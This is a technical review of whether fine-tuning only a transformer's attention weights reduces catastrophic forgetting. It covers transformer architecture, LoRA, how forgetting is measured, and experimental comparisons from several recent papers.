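# Attention-only fine-tuning, forgetting, and where transformers store facts

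## Which weights can be trained, and how is forgetting measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the text before it. Developers first pretrain it on a very large body of text, from which it learns grammar, facts and a wide range of skills. They often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions or writing code. Fine-tuning can damage abilities the model already had. Similar damage can occur when engineers replace part of a pretrained model, often to make it cheaper to run, and then retrain it.

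One proposed remedy for forgetting is to train only some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and MLP layers. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained only the attention weights of several models that handle both images and text. They reported that the models learned new tasks with little loss of their other abilities. One reason to expect this is that the MLP layers store the model's facts, so training that doesn't change those layers should preserve the facts. The remedy could work even if that explanation is wrong, so the remedy and the explanation need separate tests.

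### Inside a transformer block

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Transformers now used as language models first turn each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has one attention layer and one MLP layer, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It is the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer adds stays unless a later layer removes it.

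If $r^{(l)}$ is the residual stream after block $l$, the block computes

$$a^{(l)} = \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)})), \qquad f^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)})), \qquad r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + f^{(l)}$$

where LN is a normalisation step that rescales the vector. After the last block, one more matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The MLP layer's input includes $a^{(l)}$, the output of the attention layer just before it, so any change to the attention weights also changes what the MLP layer receives.

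The attention layer has four weight matrices, the attention projections. With $x$ as the normalised vectors, one row per token, it computes

$$Q = xW_Q, \quad K = xW_K, \quad V = xW_V, \quad A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \quad \mathrm{Attn}(x) = (AV)W_O$$

Each token gets a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot products of a token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, divides them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ (where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key) to keep the numbers moderate, and applies softmax. The result, $A$, holds the proportions in which the layer mixes the values for each token. $W_O$ converts the mixture into something the layer can add to the residual stream. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel, each with its own slice of the matrices. Elhage and colleagues describe a head's basic action as moving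 information from one token's residual stream to another's. In "The capital of France is", a head can carry information from "France" to "is", the position at which the model has to produce "Paris".

The MLP layer does no such moving. Vaswani and colleagues apply it to each position "separately and identically", so its output for one token depends only on that token's vector, although attention may already have brought information from other tokens into that vector. Their original version had two matrices. Most recent models use a gated version with three, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested and found to predict text slightly better at an equal number of weights (offering no explanation beyond "divine benevolence"):

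$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \big(\phi(xW_{\mathrm{gate}}) \odot (xW_{\mathrm{up}})\big)\,W_{\mathrm{down}}$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The value of $\phi(z)$ is close to zero when $z$ is very negative and close to $z$ when $z$ is large and positive. The gate and up matrices each map the input to a vector with several times as many entries. The gate vector, after $\phi$ is applied, scales each entry of the up vector, and the down matrix maps the result back to the width of the residual stream.

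### How much of the model is attention?

Much less than half, in current designs. Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, counts 1.84 million attention weights and 13.07 million MLP weights in each block of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 24 blocks. The model's dimensions reproduce both figures, leaving aside a few thousand minor weights:

| Matrix | Shape | Weights |
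|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | 896 × 896 | 802,816 |
| $W_K$ | 896 × 128 | 114,688 |
| $W_V$ | 896 × 128 | 114,688 |
| $W_O$ | 896 × 896 | 802,816 |
| **Attention, total** | | **1,835,008** |
| $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ | 896 × 4,864 | 4,358,144 |
| $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ | 896 × 4,864 | 4,358,144 |
| $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ | 4,864 × 896 | 4,358,144 |
| **MLP, total** | | **13,074,432** |

Training only the attention projections therefore changes about an eighth of the weights in each block. The share of the whole model is lower, about 9% (44 million of 494 million weights), because the table that maps tokens to vectors holds many of the remaining weights.

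Attention's share of a block's weights varies with the design, so training only attention restricts some models more than others. The key and value matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B are small because its 14 query heads share only two sets of keys and values. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) explains this design, called grouped-query attention, as a way to use memory efficiently when the model runs. If each query head had its own keys and values, attention would hold about a fifth of the block's weights. Attention held a third in the encoder blocks of the 2017 transformer, which had a width of 512 and an inner MLP width of 2,048.

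### Four ways to train

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the updated weights as $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, where $\Phi_0$ is the pretrained weights and $\Delta\Phi$ is the change, with one entry for each weight. Each training step computes the model's error on a batch of examples and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces that error.

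Freezing a weight means keeping its value fixed during training, though the model still uses it in its computation. Attention-only tuning trains $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ in every block and freezes the MLP layers. Zhu and colleagues also try two other selections. One trains $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ but freezes $W_O$, and the other trains $W_{\mathrm{gate}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ but freezes $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. Both are based on the fact that a block writes to the residual stream through $W_O$ and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$.

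LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, limits the kind of change a matrix can undergo. It freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, which have few weights because the rank $r$ is small. For the query matrix of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rank of 16 gives 28,672 trainable weights instead of 802,816. $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. After training, one can add $BA$ to $W_0$ so that the model runs no slower than before.

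Hu and colleagues applied LoRA only to attention weights and froze the MLP layers "both for simplicity and parameter-efficiency", and they made no claim about protecting facts. LoRA can also be applied to MLP weights, and Shapiro adds rank-16 corrections to both the attention and MLP matrices. The choice of which matrices to train is separate from the choice of how freely to let them change, and a comparison between full fine-tuning and LoRA on the attention projections changes both.

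### Scoring what a model has forgotten

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training severely damages knowledge or skills that a network had acquired earlier. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trace the idea to work by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989. Researchers usually measure forgetting by giving the model the same test before and after fine-tuning, on material unrelated to the new task, and taking the difference between the two scores.

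Many of these held-out benchmarks are multiple-choice exams. MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, and in the original procedure the model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability. C-Eval, a Chinese counterpart, has 13,948 questions in 52 disciplines, according to *WisdomBot* (2025). Researchers often run only its validation split, which has 1,346 questions according to *Rethinking LLM Language Adaptation* (2024). On a test of that size, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a fall of one point may be noise. ARC, introduced in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018), has 7,787 school science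 questions, typically with four options. In one, the model must pick the element that makes up most of the air we breathe from carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and argon.

Blind guessing scores 25% on a four-option test. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, while the largest reached 43.9%. A model that starts near 25% shows almost no knowledge that it could lose on such a test, so a steady score is no evidence that a training method preserves knowledge.

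Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing by assuming that a model either knows an answer or picks evenly among the $k$ options. If it scores $\bar a$, the share it truly knows is

$$\bar a_{\mathrm{true}} = \frac{k\,\bar a - 1}{k - 1}$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. On a four-option test a score of 70% corresponds to 60% known, and a score of 60% to about 47%. The ten-point fall in the score stands for a loss of about 13 points of knowledge.

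Harmon and colleagues also object to comparing averages, since remembering one president does not make up for forgetting another. They separately count the questions that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly before training and 680 after. The drop of 20 might consist of 60 new errors and 40 new correct answers, some of each due to chance. If the model guesses at random when it doesn't know the answer, its 300 wrong answers before training imply another 100 lucky correct ones. With an error rate of 32% after training, about 32 of those 100 would become wrong by chance, which leaves about 28 real losses. By the same reasoning, about 32 of the 40 gains are luck, which leaves about 8 real gains.

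The correction requires guesses after training to be independent of guesses before it, which is doubtful. A fine-tuned model is a modified copy of the original and probably repeats many of the original's guesses. If so, the formula removes too many losses.

A different approach skips the exam and measures how far the model's predictions have moved. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2024) scores the fine-tuned model on how well it predicts what the original model would have predicted, a measure very close to the KL divergence

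$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

in which $p$ and $q$ are the original and the fine-tuned model's probabilities for each possible next token $v$. This output shift is zero when nothing has changed. It avoids a weakness of ordinary test scores, namely that the original model may have been poor at the test to begin with. But it registers every change, harmless ones included. A model that has merely learned to answer briefly will show a shift even if it has kept all its facts.

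### What a lower score can mean

If the model chose nitrogen in the question about air before fine-tuning but gets no mark for that question afterwards, there are three possible explanations, and the score is the same for each. The link between air and nitrogen may no longer be in the weights, in which case no wording of the question will bring it back. The link may still be there, but this question no longer triggers it, while a different wording would. Or the model may answer "nitrogen" when the scoring program accepts only the letter B.

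Even without fine-tuning, models often store facts that they fail to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that preceded it in the original passage. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions (which band first played at this club, and at which club this band first played). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. The test for storage is indirect because a long passage can also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to pick facts that no one could guess from context.

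Fine-tuning can produce the same condition. Palit and colleagues trained a transformer on invented biographies and then on new ones. In some cases, recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly returned as training continued on the new facts alone, so the old facts must have survived the collapse. A slower, lasting decline in recall followed. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used the term "spurious forgetting" for drops in performance that occur because a model no longer carries out the task properly, not because it has lost knowledge.

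Problems with the form of an answer can look just as serious. Harmon and colleagues found that a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then continue into code, which made the answer hard to extract. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) had earlier reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla beat chance on MMLU when the researchers scored the text of the answers, but not when they scored the answer letters.

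### The argument for freezing the MLP layers

The case for attention-only tuning as a way to protect knowledge has three steps:

1. The MLP layers store the model's facts.
2. Training overwrites what the weights it changes had stored.
3. Freezing the MLP layers therefore keeps the facts.

Facts may not be stored only in the MLP layers. An attention layer's value and output matrices also turn one vector into another, so they could store part of the link between "France" and "Paris". If they do, freezing the MLP layers would protect only some of the facts, because attention-only tuning can change those matrices.

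Training may also change an MLP layer without destroying the facts it stores. When Palit and colleagues removed a single direction from each weight update in a pretrained language model, the model regained old facts it had stopped recalling. To the extent that forgetting works this way, full fine-tuning is less destructive than the argument assumes.

A model can still fail to recall facts stored in frozen weights. A frozen MLP layer performs the same computation as before, but its input comes partly from attention layers that have changed. If those layers no longer bring the right information about "France" to the right position, the model can fail to produce "Paris" even though no MLP weight has changed.

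Attention-only tuning might also preserve test scores for reasons unrelated to where facts are stored. It trains far fewer weights, so it may change the model less. Zhu and colleagues accept that MLP layers are a main site of factual associations, but they explain forgetting by arguing that training those layers biases the model towards the answer format of the new task. After they trained the MLP layers on a counting task, their model described ordinary pictures by counting things in them, though it still recognised what the pictures showed.

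## Does attention-only tuning forget less when a model learns a new task?

Attention-only tuning caused less forgetting in the three image-and-text models that Zhu and colleagues tested, although one of them still lost almost eight points on unrelated tests. Fewer experiments have used text alone. Their results are mixed, and some show no advantage for attention-only tuning.

### Five new skills in sequence

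The main experiment used LLaVA-OneVision. This model has a vision encoder (a network that turns an image into vectors), a projector that converts those vectors into a form the language model can use, and a 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2. Zhu and colleagues trained it on five tasks, one after another:

1. naming the species of a bird, from 32 options
2. counting objects in a picture
3. answering questions about medical images
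4. reading text in photographs
5. telling the time from an analogue clock

The model trained once on each of the 107,910 examples and never returned to an earlier task. At the start, it already read text well (76.0%) but almost always got clocks wrong (1.1%).

After the sequence, the researchers tested the model on eight held-out benchmarks, on which the original averaged 76.4%. They ran the sequence in three task orders and averaged the results. In the table, "learning" is the gain on each task straight after training on it. "Net gain" is the gain on the same tasks at the end of the sequence, when later training may have undone some of it. All figures are in percentage points.

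| Weights trained | Learning | Net gain | Held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | +29.9 | +9.2 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −0.5 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | +13.0 | −23.3 |
| MLP | +31.1 | +15.5 | −15.7 |
| MLP, gate and up only | +30.5 | +27.1 | −2.1 |
| Attention projections | +24.9 | +23.1 | −0.6 |
| Query, key and value only | +14.9 | +14.5 | +0.2 |

Attention-only tuning produced 78% as much learning as training the whole language model, with almost none of the forgetting. By the end, the attention-only model was also better at the five tasks, because training the whole language model kept damaging skills it had taught earlier.

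How much less attention-only tuning learned than MLP tuning depended on the task. When the researchers trained the original model on each task separately, attention-only tuning nearly matched MLP tuning on reading text (a gain of 3.5 points against 3.8), but fell well behind on clocks (56.0 against 73.3) and medical images (14.4 against 26.5).

The result for the gate and up matrices counts against the argument that the MLP layers must stay frozen. These matrices hold 3.8 billion weights, two-thirds of the MLP total, compared with 822 million in attention. Training them lowered scores on the abilities measured here by only 2.1 points, and the model learned more than it did with attention-only tuning. If the MLP layers store the model's facts, training can change most of their weights and leave those abilities almost intact. Perhaps the facts depend mainly on $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, which stayed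 frozen, but the experiment can't show that.

How much attention-only tuning helps depends heavily on the order of the tasks. In the order listed above, training the whole language model lowered the held-out average by 9.5 points. The average drop across all three orders was 23.3 points, so the other two must have averaged about 30. One of those two ended with counting, which did the most damage of the five tasks, and scores lost after counting partly recover when the model trains on another task. Results from attention-only tuning varied much less, from a gain of 0.1 points in the listed order to an average loss of about 1 point in the other two.

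Attention-only tuning has less of an advantage when a model needs only one new skill. After a single task, held-out scores fell by an average of 2.8 points when tuning the whole language model, 1.4 when tuning only the MLP layers and zero when tuning only attention. Most of the MLP drop came from counting and clocks. Training the MLP layers on birds or on reading text caused no drop.

Zhu and colleagues also limited forgetting without freezing the MLP layers, by training them with a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier predictions. With the tasks in the listed order, the model finished with a held-out average of 75.9% and an average of 71.0% on the five tasks. Attention-only tuning gave 76.5% and 66.6%, so the model trained with the penalty learned more but forgot slightly more. The penalty also slowed training by almost half, because a second copy of the model has to run alongside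 the first.

### Two other model families

The researchers repeated the sequence, in the listed order only, on LLaVA-NeXT (which uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) and on Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters).

| Weights trained | LLaVA-NeXT: learning | LLaVA-NeXT: held-out change | Qwen2.5-VL: learning | Qwen2.5-VL: held-out change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | +36.2 | −35.9 | +16.8 | −24.6 |
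| MLP | +34.9 | −16.3 | +17.7 | −10.9 |
| MLP, gate and up only | +28.0 | −8.7 | +16.8 | −4.6 |
| Attention projections | +28.3 | −7.7 | +16.1 | +0.6 |

Attention-only tuning caused the least forgetting in both cases, but LLaVA-NeXT's held-out average still fell by 7.7 points. About 70% of that loss came from two benchmarks. The score on ChartQA, which asks about charts, fell from 69.2% to 49.4%, and the score on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, fell from 72.7% to 48.9%. The held-out average was down only 1.2 points after four tasks, then fell another 6.5 after the clock task. Because the tasks were trained in only one order, we can't tell how typical the final figure is.

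### What the held-out tests leave out

Most of the eight benchmarks test whether a model can interpret a picture, such as a chart, a document, a diagram or a street scene. The answer is often in the image, so a model could forget many facts about the world and still do well. A steady average is therefore weak evidence that attention-only tuning protects factual knowledge.

ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, is the closest of these to a factual test. On LLaVA-OneVision, in the listed order, the score began at 95.9% and ended at 96.1% after attention-only tuning, 95.2% after MLP tuning and 90.0% after training the whole language model. MLP tuning therefore lowered the score by 0.7 points, compared with 8.2 on DocVQA, which is not what one would expect if training the MLP layers mainly erased facts. The differences were larger on LLaVA-NeXT, where the score fell from 73.2% to 70.7%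 after attention-only tuning, 65.6% after MLP tuning and 52.2% after training the whole language model. ScienceQA is still an imperfect test of factual knowledge, because many of its questions come with a picture or passage that helps.

### Evidence from text alone

*Where Should LoRA Go?* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares attention, MLP and other LoRA placements on tests that include MMLU. It uses two small hybrid models, which have recurrent components alongside attention. A recurrent component processes the text in order and keeps a fixed-size summary of it, instead of looking back at every earlier token. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers are recurrent and 6 use ordinary attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 blocks has both, side by side.

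The researchers added rank-16 LoRA corrections to one or more components, then trained each version on 2,000 examples of school mathematics, code or general conversation. The models learned mathematics best when the corrections were added only to attention. On GSM8K, a test of word problems, Qwen rose from 29.7% to 39.8% and Falcon from 38.3% to 55.5%. With corrections to every component, Qwen reached 37.5% and Falcon 50.4%, using five to ten times as many trainable weights. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that models learned less with attention-only tuning.

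To measure forgetting, Borobia and colleagues average the change in accuracy over the benchmarks that a model was not training for. Their published accuracies give the following averages, in points, where a minus sign means a loss:

| LoRA placement | Qwen: maths | Qwen: code | Qwen: chat | Falcon: maths | Falcon: code | Falcon: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | −0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 | +0.2 | +1.7 |
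| MLP | +0.5 | −1.4 | −3.2 | −1.7 | −2.4 | +0.6 |
| Recurrent | +1.4 | −5.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 | −2.0 | +2.0 |
| Everything | +0.8 | −5.2 | −4.9 | −2.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Attention-only placement beat full placement in five columns out of six and MLP-only placement in four. Borobia and colleagues conclude that it protects best against forgetting in both models. That is a little too strong, because after code training Qwen lost 11.3 points on GSM8K with attention-only placement and 9.4 with MLP-only placement. Attention-only placement had its clearest advantage in Qwen after chat training, where the GSM8K loss was 3.9 points, compared with 15.2 for MLP-only placement.

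Nearly all the large changes in these results are on GSM8K. Across all 36 trained models, the MMLU score stayed within 2.4 points of its starting value. With 512 questions and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points. No placement measurably harmed the kind of knowledge MMLU tests, so the experiment can't show that attention-only placement protects it.

Borobia and colleagues also trained each version only once, which makes one result less certain. Adding corrections to either Qwen's attention or its MLP layers improved its GSM8K score after mathematics training, but adding them to both cut the score to 14.8%, half that of the untrained model. The researchers think the two sets of changes conflict, and point out that the same combination also did badly after code and chat training. Repeat runs would help show whether they are right.

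Results from other text-only comparisons are mixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) tests a way to update a model's weights repeatedly while its distributed file stays the same, and reports less forgetting when new material is written into attention alone. With attention-only writing, the model scored 32.0 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage (lower is better here), compared with 36.4 for MLP-only writing and 45.0 with no restriction. But the attention-only version scored 79.8% on the new material and the MLP-only version 90.0%, so some of attention's advantage may come from learning less.

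*Cortex* (2026) shows that leaving the attention weights unchanged can improve both learning and retention. It tested a method for moving information from a prompt into a model's weights, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When LoRA changed only the MLP layers, the model scored 79.6% on the new material and 91.0% on retention. Changing the attention weights as well lowered the scores to 75.8% and 87.0%. This doesn't show that attention is the worse place to train, because the comparison had no attention-only version and the wider update trained more weights.

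*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) found that the choice of matrices to train made little difference to forgetting. It used a form of LoRA designed to preserve a model's reasoning, and accuracy on mathematics stayed about the same whichever matrices were trained. The method may already have prevented most of the forgetting, leaving little for the choice of matrices to affect. The choice affected learning much more. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reached 44.9% on ARC's easier questions when LoRA trained only the query, key and value matrices, against 93.7% with the full set of matrices. Training only the MLP matrices came within a point of the full set on average. The query, key and value version may have learned less partly because it did not train $W_O$.

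A safety experiment gives some support to Zhu and colleagues' other recipe, which trains the MLP layers but freezes $W_{\mathrm{down}}$. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) looked for ways to make reasoning models safer without making them worse at reasoning. Applying LoRA to the MLP layers alone gave about the same trade-off between safety and reasoning as applying it to both the MLP and attention layers. Within the MLP layers, training only $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ gave the best trade-off, and training only $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ gave a noticeably worse one.

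Researchers have not settled on whether to freeze the attention or the MLP half of a transformer block. *Learning When to Attend* (2026) adapted models to very long texts by training attention and the normalisation steps, and found this consistently better than full fine-tuning. *What Should We Freeze?* (2026) instead froze every attention weight and trained part of each MLP matrix.

### Which attention matrices matter?

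Freezing $W_O$ as well as the MLP layers reduced learning in LLaVA-OneVision from 24.9 points to 14.9, and turned a small drop in held-out performance into a small gain. Zhu and colleagues attribute both effects to restricting what attention writes to the residual stream. A head can still change which tokens it reads and what it takes from them, but it can add the result only along the 128 directions that its slice of $W_O$ provides. This limits how much training can change the model's output, whether the changes are useful or harmful.

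A simpler possible explanation is that freezing $W_O$ leaves fewer weights to train. In this model, $W_O$ holds 12.8 million of the 29.4 million attention weights in each block, or 44%. $W_Q$ is the same size, so freezing it instead would show whether the position of $W_O$ matters or only its size, but Zhu and colleagues' comparison doesn't include that version.

The other three matrices also differ in how well they learn. *Theoretical Insights into Fine-Tuning Attention Mechanism* (2025) applied LoRA to them separately. On a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the small model RoBERTa-base reached 87.5% with $W_V$ trained, 85.7% with $W_Q$ and 84.1% with $W_K$ (all at rank 8). Training $W_Q$ and $W_V$ together gave 88.9%, close to the 89.5% for all three, but these scores don't measure forgetting.

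*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) examines whether fine-tuning weakens in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning usually aims to improve answers to zero-shot prompts, which contain no examples, because few-shot prompts, which contain some, are longer and more expensive.

Their theory uses a model simple enough to solve exactly: one attention layer with no softmax and no MLP layer. Each task is a hidden vector $\theta$ with $d$ entries. An input $x$ has the answer $y = \theta^{\top}x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the prompt gives $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ followed by a new $x$. After pretraining with long prompts on many random tasks, the model's prediction is, in the limit,

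$$\hat y = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,\big(x_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x\big)$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. The query and key weights supply the part in brackets, which compares each example with the new input. The value weights pass on the example's answer. With enough examples the sum approaches $\theta^{\top}x$, the right answer. With none, the prediction is zero.

Suppose the model is now fine-tuned on a single task $\theta_0$, with no examples in its prompts. If every attention weight can change, the best solution stores $\theta_0$ in the value matrix and removes the comparison from the query and key weights. The model's only error is then noise when the prompt has no examples. When the prompt has many, their contributions average out to zero and the prediction moves towards zero, even on the task the model has just learned. If only the value matrix can change, the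 model keeps the comparison but learns the new task slightly less well.

Lee and colleagues derive formulas for the errors. With $d = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\theta_0^{\top}\Sigma\theta_0 = 1$, the average squared errors on the new task are:

| Training | No examples | Very many examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention weights | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 |

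The lowest possible error is 0.10. Here, attention-only tuning completely destroys an ability because that ability depended on the attention weights. The model is far simpler than a real transformer, but the risk is general, since freezing the MLP layers does not protect abilities that depend on attention.

Lee and colleagues then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They applied LoRA to different attention matrices and trained on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, with worked reasoning for each answer. The table shows how many points accuracy changed on the humanities questions and on the science and mathematics (STEM) questions, which were not in the training data.

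| Matrices trained | Humanities, zero-shot | STEM, zero-shot | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ | +5.69 | −2.42 | −4.07 | −5.05 |
| $W_K$ only | +2.81 | +0.06 | −1.06 | +2.30 |
| $W_V$ only | +6.59 | −5.47 | −2.38 | −0.42 |
| $W_V$ only, also trained with examples | +6.00 | −18.45 | −1.77 | −6.48 |

With seven examples in the prompt, training $W_V$ alone did less harm than training all three matrices, as the theory predicts. Without examples, the order reversed for STEM, where the score fell 5.47 points after training $W_V$ alone and 2.42 points after training all three. The test had 1,000 questions across four subject groups, or roughly 250 in each, so the standard error of a single score is nearly 3 points, and most of these differences could be noise.

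The fall of 18.45 points is too large for that. It came from training $W_V$ on a mixture of prompts with and without examples. In theory, this mixture should cause some loss on other tasks, but only when the prompt contains examples. The model may have forgotten some science, or the training may have changed how it answers. In either case the MLP layers were frozen, so freezing them is not enough to keep an MMLU score steady.

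## Is attention special, or is the change to the model just smaller?

Attention-only tuning may cause less forgetting simply because it trains fewer weights, teaches the model less or changes its predictions less. An experiment has to hold these three factors equal to show whether attention itself matters, and few of the comparisons so far do.

### What a fair comparison has to match

The simplest thing to match is the number of trained weights. Qwen2.5-0.5B has about seven times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so training all of each makes the comparison very uneven. Applying LoRA to both at the same rank $r$ narrows the gap to about three times, because the shapes of the matrices give each attention layer $5{,}632r$ trainable weights and each MLP layer $17{,}280r$. To match a rank of 16 in attention, the MLP would need a rank of about 5.

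The comparison should also match the amount learned, because learning slightly less can prevent a lot of forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 40 million tokens of Korean text. They measured learning as the fall in the model's loss on Korean and forgetting as the rise in its loss on English and code, both in nats per token. A rise of 0.63 nats means the model's probability for the correct next token falls, on average, to about half its previous value.

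| Training | Learning rate | Learned | Forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0001 | 0.376 | 0.629 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.00003 | 0.319 | 0.137 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.001 | 0.233 | 0.121 |

Lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, removed 78% of the forgetting from full fine-tuning and only 15% of the learning. LoRA forgot 81% less than full fine-tuning at the original learning rate but only 12% less than at the lower one, so its apparent advantage depends largely on the learning rate used for full fine-tuning.

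Output shift is harder to match. If researchers measure it on text unrelated to the new task, matching it comes close to matching forgetting itself, so the comparison can no longer reveal a difference. They could instead match it on the new task's examples and then measure how much each method damages other abilities. Attention-only tuning could also work because it shifts the outputs less. It would still be useful, but its success would be weak evidence about where facts are stored.

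### Freezing half the weights at random

*HFT* (Hui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) froze half of each transformer block without trying to identify which half held the model's knowledge. In Llama 2, the method, Half Fine-Tuning, randomly freezes two of the four attention matrices and one or two of the three MLP matrices, so that half the weights stay fixed overall. The idea came from an experiment on the chat version of Llama 2-7B, which answered 3.3% of TriviaQA's trivia questions correctly, compared with 40.2% for the pretrained model. Resetting half of the chat model's weights to their pretrained values raised its score to 21.3%.

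They then trained the pretrained model on a large collection of instructions. The table shows its average scores on six tests of general ability, such as mathematics and coding, and on three tests of factual knowledge.

| Training | General ability | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 41.0 | 14.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, half the learning rate | 40.4 | 13.7 |
| Half Fine-Tuning | 42.9 | 18.1 |
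| LoRA | 38.0 | 22.2 |

Half Fine-Tuning prevented about 40% of the drop in scores on factual questions, and the model learned slightly more than it did with full fine-tuning. Halving the learning rate didn't help, so smaller steps can't explain the benefit here, although they made a large difference in the Korean experiment. Across five random choices of which matrices to freeze, the average score on factual questions stayed between 17.8 and 18.3. A model can keep more of its factual recall than it would with full fine-tuning even when about half of its MLP weights are free to change, and which half seems to matter little.

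The choice of which weights to freeze mattered more when Hui and colleagues trained a model on eight tasks in sequence. Scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 10.2 points with full fine-tuning. They fell by 9.2 points when the researchers froze matrices chosen from anywhere in the model, 8.3 when they froze every other block, and 5.6 when they froze half of each kind of matrix within every block. All three freezing methods freeze a mixture of attention and MLP weights, so the experiment can't show which kind is safer to train.

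LoRA preserved factual recall best, but it gained only 3.6 points in general ability, compared with 6.6 for full fine-tuning. This is consistent with *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024), which, as Zhu and colleagues summarise it, found that LoRA reduces both learning and forgetting compared with full fine-tuning. When a study applies LoRA only to attention and finds little forgetting, LoRA itself may be a large part of the reason.

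### Does output shift explain the difference?

Shenfeld and colleagues reported in *RL's Razor* (2025) that forgetting correlates with the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the tuned model's. According to Zhu and colleagues, Shenfeld's group used this correlation to explain why models forget less after reinforcement learning on their own answers than after training on answers written for them. The correlation alone is weak evidence that the divergence causes forgetting, because any damage that lowers a model's scores must also change its outputs.

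Zhu and colleagues looked for a more specific link. As their model learned to count, they measured how much probability it gave to numbers when describing ordinary pictures. That probability rose and held-out scores fell as they trained the MLP layers. The probability stayed close to its original level when they trained only attention.

The penalty they tried with MLP tuning, a form of distillation, limits the shift directly. It adds a second term to the usual training loss:

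$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \lambda\,\tau^2\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\mathrm{old}}^{(\tau)} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{new}}^{(\tau)}\big)$$

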